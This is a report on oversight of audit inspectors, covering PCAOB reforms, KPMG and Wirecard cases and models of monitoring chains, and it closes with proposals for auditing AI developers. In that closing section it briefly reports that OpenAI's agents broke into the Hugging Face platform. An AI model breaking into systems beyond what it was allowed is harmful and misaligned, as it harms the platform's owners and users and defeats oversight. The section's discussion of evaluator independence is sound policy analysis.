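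But the tribunal also thought that the deception might never have come to light if KPMG had not reported it, according to City AM. The FRC had announced an investigation of Carillion's audits in January 2018, the month the company collapsed. KPMG reported the first problems with the inspection later that year, and the FRC opened a case in November, according to the FRC (2021). By the time KPMG reported them, there was already a serious risk that any false document in the Carillion papers would be discovered.

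The Regenersis inspection had ended years earlier, and the FRC added it to the case only in July 2019, after KPMG reported it too. If Carillion had survived, perhaps nobody would have looked again at the Regenersis goodwill paper.

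## Inspecting a firm's quality controls instead of single audits

An inspector who reads an audit file relies on a record that the audit team wrote. The PCAOB's new leaders plan to inspect mainly the audit firm's quality control system, and to read files largely to check whether that system works.

### What each kind of inspection needs

Inspectors judge a finished audit by reviewing the file and talking to the people who wrote it, to determine whether the auditors had enough evidence on the day they signed the audit report. Judging a quality control system requires evidence about the firm, such as how it decides which clients to accept, how many audits each partner runs, whom it promotes, and what its internal reviewers found.

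In Deloitte's audit of Issuer A, the team never tested the controls over prices. An inspector reviewing only that audit can stop after finding that the test is missing, but one reviewing the firm's quality controls has to find out why nobody at Deloitte noticed. The firm's template may have left prices out, in which case other audits probably lack the test too. Or the template may have been fine and the team overworked.

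In its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), the PCAOB said it would assess the design, implementation and operation of a firm's controls. Suppose a firm requires its partners to consult head office whenever a client might fail. The design is sound if head office knows enough to challenge a partner and has the authority to overrule one. The firm has implemented the rule if it has hired the experts and told the partners to call them. To learn whether the rule operates, inspectors have to go back to the audit files to list the clients in trouble, see which partners called, and read what happened next.

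### The chairman's case

Logothetis, who worked in the audit profession for more than four decades before becoming the board's chairman, argued for the change in the June 2026 speech at the University of Southern California. His premise, as usually paraphrased, is that audit quality comes from systems, not from isolated engagements (single jobs for a client).

BDO's American firm had about four times the Big Four's deficiency rate in 2025, which is hard to attribute to a few careless people. But about two thirds of BDO's inspected audits passed, so knowing which firm did an audit isn't enough to tell whether that audit would pass inspection.

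One of Logothetis's two examples besides Arthur Andersen was Adelphia, a cable television company with an accounting scandal in the early 2000s. The government alleged that Adelphia's audit firm identified the danger through its own system, marked the audit for extra scrutiny and brought in a special review partner, but that the partner's work never became an effective check on the outcome.

The other example is Marcum, an audit firm with many SPAC clients, which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. The SEC brought its case against Marcum in 2023, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The SEC and the PCAOB alleged that quality controls had failed across the firm, partly because it had grown faster than its capacity. This led to poor supervision, documentation and risk assessment in individual audits, and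 to weak reviews by the second partner.

Marcum is the better example of why inspecting quality controls can help. An inspector who compared the number of new clients with the number of partners might have spotted the risk before anyone signed a bad opinion, and no finished audit file would have shown it. Adelphia suggests nearly the opposite, because the auditor's system would have looked good until someone read what the special review partner actually did. Logothetis also chose all of these firms because their audits had failed, so measuring how well a weak system predicts failure would require counting firms with weak systems and decent audits too.

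The board picks what Logothetis called "a non-statistical sample of audits" and draws conclusions about the whole firm with fairly little direct testing of its quality controls. This weakness would remain even if the sample were random. Suppose a rule requiring partners to consult head office applies to 4 percent of a firm's audits, and partners ignore it half the time. Inspectors who read 64 randomly chosen files have a 27 percent chance of seeing no breach. If they instead pick 20 audits of clients in trouble, where the rule applies, and check whether the partners called, the chance of missing the problem is about one in a million.

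Logothetis concludes that the board should test the system directly and use files to corroborate what it finds. He also gave some assurances:

- The board will keep "a baseline of traditional file reviews". The number of files and the way inspectors choose them will change, and inspectors may end up opening more of them.
- Firms should not be able to anticipate where inspectors will look.
- The board does not intend to move findings into less visible parts of its reports.

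CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem* reports that in April, Logothetis told the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group that an inspection of Coca-Cola's audit would concentrate on income taxes, the area of highest risk for a worldwide company. Coca-Cola's auditors can predict that too, and auditors may spend fewer hours on accounts they don't expect inspectors to read. Inspectors who follow obvious risks therefore also need to select some files and accounts at random.

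### Systems that look good on paper

The old peer reviews also examined firms' quality controls, and Andersen passed its last one as Enron was collapsing. PCAOB inspections have a large advantage over peer reviews because firms can't choose their inspectors. But even an independent inspector can wrongly conclude that a firm does good work because its quality control manual is good.

KPMG's training records would have looked fine while its auditors were sharing exam answers. Inspectors could have found the cheating only by testing what the auditors knew or by looking at how they had passed.

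PCAOB inspectors often criticize auditors for confirming only that a manager approved an estimate, and not asking what the manager checked. Inspectors would make the same mistake if they confirmed only that a second partner approved each audit, and did not ask what that partner checked.

### Less for investors to see

A firm can keep criticism of its quality controls secret by fixing the problem in time, so if inspectors spend more of their time on quality controls, more of what they learn will probably stay secret.

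Logothetis thinks the board can tell the public a lot without revealing restricted criticism, and cites Marcum as proof. But the public knows about Marcum's system from the government's charges, not from an inspection report, and the board can't bring charges against every firm with a weak system. It could take a smaller step, such as pointing out in the public part of a report that four deficient audits all lacked the same test. Congress would have to change the law for the board to publish criticisms that a firm has fixed in time.

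That is a pity, because Lennox and Pittman's results suggest that system findings are the ones clients care about most.

Firms would also be harder to compare if inspectors read fewer files. Suppose 10 percent of one firm's audits are deficient and 30 percent of another's. If inspectors read 60 random files at each, the worse firm's report will almost certainly show more deficient audits. If they read 20 at each, there is a 7 percent chance that it won't. Most real differences between large firms are smaller than 20 percentage points.

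If inspectors follow a different hunch at each firm, the deficiency rate will depend partly on how good the hunch was, and reading more files won't fix that. The board could avoid most of this problem by choosing the baseline files at random and publishing their results separately every year, with the numbers for each firm.

### Do quality control findings mean anything?

Research gives some reason to think that criticism of a firm's quality control system is related to the quality of its audits, though the evidence is thin. If the two are related, the criticism is more than a matter of opinion.

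In one draft of Aobdia and Petacchi's study, the extra hours before an internal inspection improved clients' accounts only where the PCAOB considered the firm's inspection programme effective. If that result holds, PCAOB inspectors could tell effective programmes from ones that mostly generated paperwork, though internal inspection is only one part of a quality control system.

Aobdia's earlier finding that accounts improved most when the board had criticized the firm's system as well as the audit suggests that fixing a system helps. But firms with faulty systems may simply have had the most room to improve.

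So inspectors can probably learn something from a firm's system of quality controls. But none of this evidence shows that they would learn more per hour than they do from audit files, which the board would need to know before deciding how to divide its time.

### Who supports the change

The board asked for comments on its priorities in March 2026, before it had drafted a plan. One question was how to improve reporting "under a quality control-focused inspection program" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB requests feedback on 5-year strategic plan amid leadership changes*), so the board evidently had a direction in mind. It received nearly 70 letters, more than twice as many as either of its last two draft plans drew.

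The audit profession favors inspecting firms' quality controls. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's policy body, asked the board to build firms' quality control systems into the design of inspections and to focus its reports on material matters (*Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, 2026). Audit committee members who advise the center called for more focus on risk and quality control (Center for Audit Quality, *ACC Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, 2026). Texas accountants also supported the later draft plan, but urged the board to balance open reporting with due process and accuracy (TXCPA, *PSC Supports PCAOB Draft Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives*, 2026).

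Audit firms may well believe that inspecting their quality controls instead of single audits would produce better audits. They also have an interest in the change, since it would shift attention from published findings to ones that mostly stay confidential.

Investors complained mainly about the reports. At the April meeting of the Investor Advisory Group, Diana Glassman of the investment manager Federated Hermes called them "very noisy". Ken Goldman, a former finance chief of Yahoo, wanted a summary of the key findings and a clearer distinction between real errors and "paperwork issues". He also said he had to ask for the reports, and suggested requiring firms to give them to audit committees every year. A representative of one large audit firm had told Logothetis that audit committees "have tuned out the PCAOB".

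These are fair complaints, but the board could fix all of them without changing what it inspects.

### What firms must do under QC 1000

Inspectors need a standard to measure a firm's quality controls against. Logothetis calls the board's new quality control standard, QC 1000, the foundation of the redesign. The board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, drawing on the international standard for quality management.

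Under QC 1000, a firm must identify what could go wrong with its audits, given its own clients and staff, set up responses to each risk, and monitor whether they work. Once a year it must evaluate the whole system and report the result to the board on the new Form QC, which key people at the firm certify, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*. They certify it in their own names, much as company executives have certified accounts since 2002.

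The new board reopened the standard before it had taken effect. It adopted a set of amendments on 9 September 2026, which the PCAOB (2026) said would cut costs without compromising its mission. The main changes are these:

| Subject | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer of the firm's evaluation | Required at firms that audit more than 100 issuers | Not required |
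| Registered firms that do no work under PCAOB standards | Had to design a system anyway | Exempt |
| After a deficiency in one audit | Check whether other audits have it too | Check only if the deficiency is serious |
| Date of the yearly evaluation | 30 September | The firm chooses |
| Keeping records of the system | Seven years | Five years |

The third change lets firms skip searching their other audits after a small lapse, even though small lapses are sometimes the first sign of a bad template. Firms must still search after a serious deficiency, as Deloitte did after its 2004 inspection. A deficiency is serious if it left, or could have left, the auditors without enough evidence for their conclusion or with the wrong conclusion, which covers anything like a Part I.A finding.

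Another amendment lets a firm count its other safeguards against the same risk when it decides whether its system has a deficiency. This is reasonable in principle, since a second safeguard may well catch what the first misses. But it also gives a firm that wants a good evaluation another way to justify one, so inspectors will have to test whether the second safeguard works.

QC 1000 still takes effect on 15 December 2026. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and Prickett (2026) confirmed in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that they did not change the effective date. The board had already postponed that date once, by a year. Under that timetable, firms would file their first Form QC by 30 November 2027, according to PolicyRisk's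 *Auditors Gain Year-Long Breather on New Rules*, though firms can now choose a different evaluation date.

### The outside reviewer

The most disputed amendment removed a requirement that large firms have at least one independent outside reviewer examine the main judgments behind their evaluations of their own quality control systems. In 2023, only 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms were large enough for the requirement to apply. In 2024 the PCAOB called independent external oversight "essential" at firms with large issuer practices.

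The rule had problems from the start. SEC Commissioner Peirce (2024) asked what the reviewer would do in practice and what would happen if the reviewer and the firm disagreed. Some firms later told the board that they were struggling to find qualified people (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*).

Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors wrote to the board in July on behalf of members of its Investor Advisory Group, asking it to keep some form of independent challenge. He argued that the board had overstated the cost by using the pay of directors at S&P 500 companies as a benchmark, although the reviewer's job would be much narrower than a director's. He also thought the benefit was greater than the board had stated, because private equity firms are buying into accounting firms.

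Logothetis replied that the audit firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly remove its own reviewer, who would therefore have reason to please the firm. A real safeguard would need someone else to control the appointment and pay, which would be hard to arrange at a private firm. Logothetis added that anyone who wants an outside review can still buy one on the free market.

The weakness is real, but audits have it too, since companies choose and pay their auditors. Congress responded by having the auditors inspected rather than making audits voluntary. The board could have inspected the outside reviewers' work in the same way.

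As a compromise, it could also have kept the rule for the five firms that audit more than 500 issuers. George Botic, the former acting chair, voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed by this one, and doubted that those five firms would have trouble with cost or recruitment. He also thought that nobody could measure the costs and benefits well enough to settle the question, either in 2024 or now. He seems right about that. Without the rule, the PCAOB's inspectors are the only outsiders required to test a large firm's account of its own system.

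### What the board has committed itself to

The board approved its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 on 19 November 2026, according to PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board plans to overhaul inspections to catch audit shortfalls faster, and to be more open about what inspectors find. The board also plans to aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage.

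The July draft had given more detail on inspections. The board intended to assess firms' quality control systems and to "supplement and reinforce" that work with reviews of individual audits. The draft set no minimum number of audit files to review and no date for the switch. Those details may depend on the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside experts that the board announced on 28 May 2026 to help redesign the programme. Applications closed on 15 June.

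One objective in the draft was to revise how the PCAOB decides whether a firm has fixed its quality controls, and to consider whether the firm's system prevents the same problem from coming back. This objective drew little attention but could matter a lot for investors. The law already lets the board judge whether a fix is satisfactory, so if it began to reject fixes that exist mainly on paper, more of its criticism would become public after twelve months without any change in the law.

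## Who checks the inspectors

The PCAOB inspects auditors because they may be careless or go easy on a client. Inspectors may also be careless, or go easy on a firm. If that is a reason to check them, it is also a reason to check whoever checks them, and so on without end. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem in a satire on marriage, when he asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife.

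In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treats the regress as a question about enforcement, which succeeds when breaking a rule is less attractive than obeying it. Some economists had argued that well-designed rules need no enforcer, because at a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Hurwicz answered that this argument covers only the moves that the rules allow, and that a supervisor may still gain from a forbidden one, such as taking a bribe.

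Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could end in several ways. It can end with what the lecture calls "intervenors", people with honest standards and enough power to discipline the guards below them, though they may be rare. It can also end with people acting out of self-interest. In one of Hurwicz's examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers and protected them from blame. And if the supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove them, so the public that the guards protect is also at the top of the chain.

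In the United States, inspectors answer to the board, the board answers to the SEC, and the SEC answers to an elected president and Congress, so voters are meant to be the final check. But few people are likely to choose a candidate because of audit inspections, so this check is weak unless something goes badly wrong.

### Why more levels don't help

Hurwicz also suggested that three guards could watch each other in a circle. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects that the guards could easily collude, since each has some power over the guard who watches him. Strulovici then asks whether a long monitoring chain would work if everyone in it were selfish and could make deals with the next person.

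Suppose a monitor earns a reward for exposing the monitor below, who then pays a penalty. If the penalty is larger than the reward, both do better by hiding the misconduct and splitting the difference. The reward must therefore be at least as large as the penalty. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. To prevent that, a false accuser must face a penalty, and it has to exceed the reward because false accusers sometimes get away with it. If *q* is the chance of punishment, then

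next reward ≥ penalty for a false accusation ≥ current reward / *q*

If *q* is 80 percent, rewards must rise by at least a quarter at each level, and more than ninefold over ten levels. No limited budget can pay for that. Cutting the chain short doesn't help either. The last monitor has no reason to investigate because nobody checks it, so the monitor before it can safely make things up, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first.

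Strulovici takes this as evidence that institutions need some people who behave ethically. That is close to Hurwicz's point about intervenors, though it leaves open how to find such people.

### An outsider who comes at random

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor to monitor a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may be to rely on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

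In a simplified example, a manager offers the internal auditor $50,000 to hide something, and the auditor would lose $500,000 if the external auditor found out. If external audits happen more than 10 percent of the time, the expected loss is larger than the bribe. Raising the manager's punishment can backfire, because a manager with more to lose will offer a bigger bribe.

PCAOB inspections are similar in that the board visits only occasionally and the company doesn't choose the inspector. This model needs no further inspector only because it assumes the external auditor is honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped that assumption and asked whether two corruptible supervisors could keep each other honest.

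Suppose the manager gains $100,000 if both supervisors lie, and so can offer each of them at most $50,000. If their reports differ, the truthful supervisor can prove it and collects $60,000, and the liar pays a $60,000 penalty.

| | The other supervisor tells the truth | The other supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $0 | $60,000 |
| Lie | −$10,000 | $50,000 |

Each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The arrangement works only if the two cannot coordinate, and sending both every time is expensive.

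If the second supervisor is sent only some of the time and supervisors never know whether they are first or second, they may all take bribes. Even an enormous penalty won't stop them, because nobody is left to expose anyone. If they always know, the manager can afford to buy off the second one. Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling the second supervisor only sometimes. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect the reward for exposing it, and will want a larger bribe than the manager can afford. By their formulas, a reward of $85,000 and a penalty of $220,000 are enough if the second supervisor comes half the time and learns of being second in half of those cases.

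They had in mind organizations that outsiders can't easily audit, such as the US Internal Revenue Service, whose records are confidential. Inspection files are confidential too. The PCAOB could have a second team of its own inspectors re-inspect some audits without showing the files to outsiders.

### Testing the monitor

Both of Kofman and Lawarrée's models assume that supervisors learn the truth without effort. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies a monitor who might not bother to look.

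Rahman's earlier draft, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till, and pays Bob only if his report matches what she did.

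Suppose counting the till takes Bob $5 worth of effort, and Ann takes money from it on 10 percent of nights. She pays him $60 for reporting a mismatch on those nights and $6.67 for reporting none on the others.

| What Bob does | Pay when Ann took nothing | Pay when Ann took money | Average gain per night, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | $6.67 | $60 | $7 |
| Doesn't count, always reports no mismatch | $6.67 | $0 | $6 |
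| Doesn't count, always reports a mismatch | $0 | $60 | $6 |

Counting is the best choice, and costs Ann $12 a night on average. These payments are 20 percent above the level at which Bob would be indifferent. If she tested him on only 1 percent of nights, the average cost would stay the same, but the payment for catching a test would have to be $600. As tests become rarer, the payments grow without limit, and a real employer would run out of money or credibility.

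The scheme works only if Ann knows the right answer, Bob can't tell a test from an ordinary night, and nobody tips him off. Rahman admits that it is vulnerable to collusion. In the paper's main model, the worker, who corresponds to the missing money in this example, could tell the monitor what to report. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker could also collude.

Rahman also answers the regress in which every monitor needs another monitor. If no test could distinguish a monitor's shortcut from real monitoring, the shortcut must reveal the same misconduct, so no one needs to prevent it. In a version of the model with two workers, the payments among the workers and the monitor always add up to zero, so the owner gains nothing by lying about the results and needs no monitor.

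Similar tests are common outside restaurants. Rahman's examples include the U.S. Transportation Security Administration, which shows images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors, and police departments that left wallets of marked cash near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

Audit inspectors would be harder to test. The PCAOB could take an old file, remove one important audit test, and see whether an inspector notices. But inspectors also interview the auditors, who would have to cooperate, and the plan might not stay secret once an audit firm knew about it. KPMG obtained the board's confidential inspection lists three years in a row.

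Common real errors create another difficulty. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob will find the gap, report it and lose his pay. That can't happen in Rahman's model, where the worker does as the owner asks. But inspectors often read audits with real deficiencies, so a regulator could safely score them only on the planted errors. Those scores would measure how often inspectors miss a problem, but not how often they criticize a good audit.

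### Who can correct the board

In practice, the PCAOB relies less on such tests than on outside bodies with power over it. The SEC has the most power, but it reviews an inspection finding only if the audit firm asks. Courts hear appeals against penalties but not against findings.

Congress can change the law or call the board to a hearing. Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, writes on CLS Blue Sky Blog that congressional oversight of the board has been weak for many years, though a change in party control or a rise in restatements might revive it. Congress might also be able to see confidential inspection information, because the confidentiality rule has an exception for information presented in a "public proceeding". No court has decided whether that includes a congressional hearing, but Kramer thinks it probably does, because Congress is unlikely to have meant to exclude itself.

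Outsiders can check some of the inspectors' work using the published reports, but these omit findings that the board dropped and problems that inspectors never noticed. Academics such as Aobdia can check more using the confidential files, but only if the board gives them access.

Most of these checks protect audit firms from harsh inspectors. A firm can contest a finding, but investors who suspect that inspectors missed something have no way to object, and usually can't find out which audits were inspected. Suppose inspectors make ten unfair findings and miss ten real deficiencies. If firms get eight of the unfair findings removed, the published total will be eight below the true number of deficiencies, even though each removal was correct.

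### Inspectors who used to be auditors

An inspector has to recognize when an auditor has tested a bank's loan losses poorly, and most people who can do that learned how at audit firms. Many could also go back to work there. An inspector may therefore sympathize with former colleagues or avoid offending a future employer.

Hiring only people from outside the profession would make inspectors more independent but probably worse at the job, and auditors already complain that inspectors lack expertise. The law limits how many accountants can serve as board members, but this limit doesn't cover the staff, who do the inspecting.

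The hope of a job at an audit firm may not make inspectors lenient. A firm in trouble wants to hire someone who knows how inspectors find faults, so a reputation for finding them might help an inspector's career. KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB after bad inspection results, but it also obtained from him the board's confidential list of KPMG audits to be inspected. A waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected would make such information less useful, though it would also make inspection work less attractive to good auditors.

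Lower salaries at the board save money, but they may leave it with candidates who have already grown rich in auditing or who expect to do so afterwards.

### The regulator who bought Wirecard shares

Ralf Bose, a former senior partner at KPMG, had run the German audit regulator APAS since 2016. According to Reuters, he bought shares in Wirecard on 28 April 2020 and sold them on 20 May, the month before the company collapsed.

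While Bose owned the shares, APAS upgraded its preliminary review of EY's Wirecard audits, according to Bloomberg's *Audit Regulator Who Bought Wirecard Shares Faces Scrutiny*. APAS was also in confidential talks about Wirecard with Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, according to a Financial Times report cited in City A.M.'s *German audit watchdog head faces investigation over Wirecard share trading*.

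Nobody outside APAS would normally have learned of the trades, because strict secrecy laws protect it. Those laws don't apply to a parliamentary inquiry, and the German parliament had opened one into Wirecard. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 10. Sitzung* (2020) lists Bose as a witness at the hearing on 10 December. Shortly before midnight Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democratic member, asked, "Did you ever actually own Wirecard shares?" Bose said yes, according to the NZ Herald.

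The economics minister, Peter Altmaier, announced an investigation the next day. The following Monday, the federal agency that houses APAS said Bose was no longer in charge, to protect the regulator's integrity while the agency established the facts. Reuters reported at the time that there was no evidence Bose had broken any rules.

Bose lost money on the trades, which is some evidence that he wasn't exploiting inside knowledge, but he still had a conflict of interest. While he held the shares, he stood to lose money if his agency's investigation of EY damaged confidence in Wirecard's accounts. If his conduct really broke no rule, the rules were too weak. Altmaier later told the inquiry that APAS would tighten them, according to the International Business Times.

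Elected politicians discovered the trades that the regulator's own arrangements had missed, much as Hurwicz hoped. But the inquiry began only after a large company collapsed, and the trades came to light only because one member asked a question late at night. A rule against owning shares in companies whose auditors APAS oversees, with brokers reporting staff trades directly to a compliance officer, would have relied much less on luck.

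### A new board and a smaller budget

In the United States, the argument has been about control of the regulator. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for the second Trump administration, recommended abolishing the PCAOB. In 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision.

The SEC then kept the board but changed its members. Logothetis, Calabria and Laughton joined in February 2026, and Hauptman followed on 10 August. Botic, a former head of the inspection programme, is the only member left from the previous board. Laughton came from the PCAOB's senior staff, and both Botic and Laughton knew the inspection process well.

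The PCAOB's budget has shrunk more gradually than its membership changed. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before. A board member said in a speech, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, that the board was already spending about 6 percent less than its 2025 budget allowed, so the drop from actual spending was only 3.7 percent. The budget provided for 817 employees at the end of 2026, down from 864. It also paid for all legally required inspections and for inspections in China and Hong Kong at their existing level.

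Kramer cites a May 2026 Financial Times headline about the board weighing deep cuts. In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, as Umesh reported. The SEC has the final say on that budget, which would be 3 percent below 2026's and about 12 percent below 2025's, before inflation.

Enforcement fell faster, with over a quarter fewer disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024. None of the new members had arrived yet, so they can't have caused this. The previous board oversaw the drop and also drew up the 2026 budget, but it did so under an SEC with new leaders and while Congress was considering whether to abolish the board.

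### The case for reining in the board

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, supported the smaller budget when the SEC approved it in January. His *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the board's "considerable authority" over audit firms. The board writes the rules, inspects firms for compliance, brings the cases and imposes the penalties. Few private businesses face a single body with so many powers, which is a reason for somebody to have the power to replace the inspectors.

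Public companies and broker-dealers must pay a fee to fund the board and can't take their business elsewhere. Atkins says the fee functions like a tax. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, he voted against the board's budget because he thought its members' salaries were too high, and he warned that if the SEC did not oversee their pay, "nobody else can". The 2026 budget cut the chair's salary by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent.

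Atkins also complained in 2007 that the board had no long-term strategic plan. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a bigger budget improves audits or only enlarges the regulator. He wants measurable goals, fewer needlessly complex rules, and a board that concentrates on its core duties under the law.

Reformers are right that some requirements are excessive. The 2024 version of QC 1000 would have required even firms that performed no PCAOB audits to design a quality control system for them. Auditors also have a fair complaint if an unclear rule lets an inspector fault a judgment in hindsight. That would probably lead to more paperwork defending the judgment rather than a better audit. Some investors want clearer priorities too.

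The fee is the weakest part of the reformers' case. It came to about $306 million in 2026, so even a company that made up 1 percent of the market would pay at most about $3 million, and the latest reduction saved it less than $1 million. In the budget speech, the board member called the PCAOB a cost-effective way to protect investors, given the size of American capital markets. The reformers' argument is stronger on the work that rules impose on auditors and companies, which probably costs much more than the board does.

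### The case that the board is being captured

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Kramer fears that the SEC may be pushing the new board, or that the board may be pushing its staff, to go easy on the largest firms. Audit firms have a strong interest in milder inspections and employ good lawyers. The benefits of tough inspections are spread over millions of investors, most of whom will never notice if inspections get weaker.

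This fear is more serious because the SEC can remove board members without showing that they did anything wrong. Members who have just seen nearly all their predecessors replaced may hesitate to approve a report the SEC would dislike. King & Spalding's advice to challenge more findings suggests the industry has noticed the change.

Neither the new appointments nor the smaller budget is by itself evidence of capture. An elected government is entitled to want a cheaper regulator with simpler rules, and a board that nobody could replace would be accountable to no one. The board took comments on its strategic plan and adopted the changes to its quality control standard in public, where investors could object and Botic could explain his disagreement.

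Individual findings, such as whether Deloitte had enough evidence for one company's revenue, shouldn't depend on who won an election. If the SEC or the board removes a finding, it does so in private. Capture is hard to rule out here because general rules are under political control and particular cases are handled in secret. The low deficiency rates of 2025 are consistent with capture but don't establish it.

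The SEC and the board could publish each year how many draft findings the firms contested and how many the board or the SEC removed, without naming any company. A sudden jump in removals would prompt questions from Congress, and a steady low number would be good evidence that findings were not being removed improperly.

### Former EY partners

Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY. The SEC's chief accountant, who can decide requests for review of inspection findings, is a former EY partner. Among the Big Four, EY's deficiency rate fell the most and its report came out last.

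Kramer asks whether all three recused themselves from decisions about EY. The PCAOB's ethics rules may have required Logothetis and his chief of staff to do so if EY challenged its draft report, but Kramer finds the rules unclear on this point. When Kramer wrote in September 2026, neither the board nor the SEC had publicly addressed the question. It isn't known whether EY challenged anything, and there is no evidence that any of the three acted improperly.

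Recusal would have been practical because the board had four members when it completed EY's report in July, so three could have decided without Logothetis. Recusal is less practical for a regulator with many alumni of the same few firms, and it solves only part of the problem. A former EY partner who stays out of EY's case still judges EY's competitors. A chair who doesn't vote on a report still helps choose the people who run inspections and sets their priorities.

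The law may prevent the board from saying who voted on a particular finding. But the board could publish a standing list of which audit firms' cases each member and senior official stays out of, and the SEC could do the same for its chief accountant. Investors would no longer have to guess who is recused from which firms' cases, and the lists would reveal nothing about any inspection.

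## Proposals to oversee the auditors of AI companies

A listed company must hire an auditor, and the auditor must submit to inspection. Most companies that develop AI have no such duty yet. Outsiders examine them by agreement, on terms that the companies largely set.

### Who examines AI developers now

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, does much of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal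 AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR relies mainly on donations, but it also accepts in-kind help from the companies it examines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated the break-in with about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The OpenAI model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

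Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which seems the more serious problem. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, but Anthropic could end METR's access without bringing in another evaluator.

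### Two papers

Before any of these arrangements existed, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an audit oversight board for AI. The board would accredit auditors, set standards for them and help them get access to the systems they want to examine. The PCAOB has never needed to help auditors get access, because companies have to open their books to the auditors they hire. But Raji and colleagues were concerned with outside auditors whom the company has not hired and may not want, and a company would find it harder to turn them away if a public board had vetted them.

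*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes giving private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, "deep, secure access to non-public information" so they can check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. It grades audits by four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks meant to withstand deception by the developer.

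The institute doesn't want companies "grading their own homework", but it also doesn't want to rely only on governments, which may lack the expertise. Most of its proposal concerns the auditors rather than a body to oversee them. If a market for these auditors grows, though, developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, who will have the same reasons as accountants to go easy on a client.

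### Laws and bills in the United States

Illinois has the first state law that requires audits of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most capable models must hire an independent third party to audit them annually if the developers earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The power to sue a developer falls far short of annual inspections of auditors' files.

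*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. A developer that promises monthly tests and misses one could therefore fail, while one that promises only "regular" tests could pass with two a year. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed from the law during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

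California has regulated AI auditors more than the audits themselves. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills together. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up what the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls a voluntary framework. By 2028 a state agency must start designating "independent verification organizations", which must show that they are expert, use credible methods and are independent of the developers they assess. The California Legislature's *SB 813* also requires each organization to report to the agency and the legislature every year.

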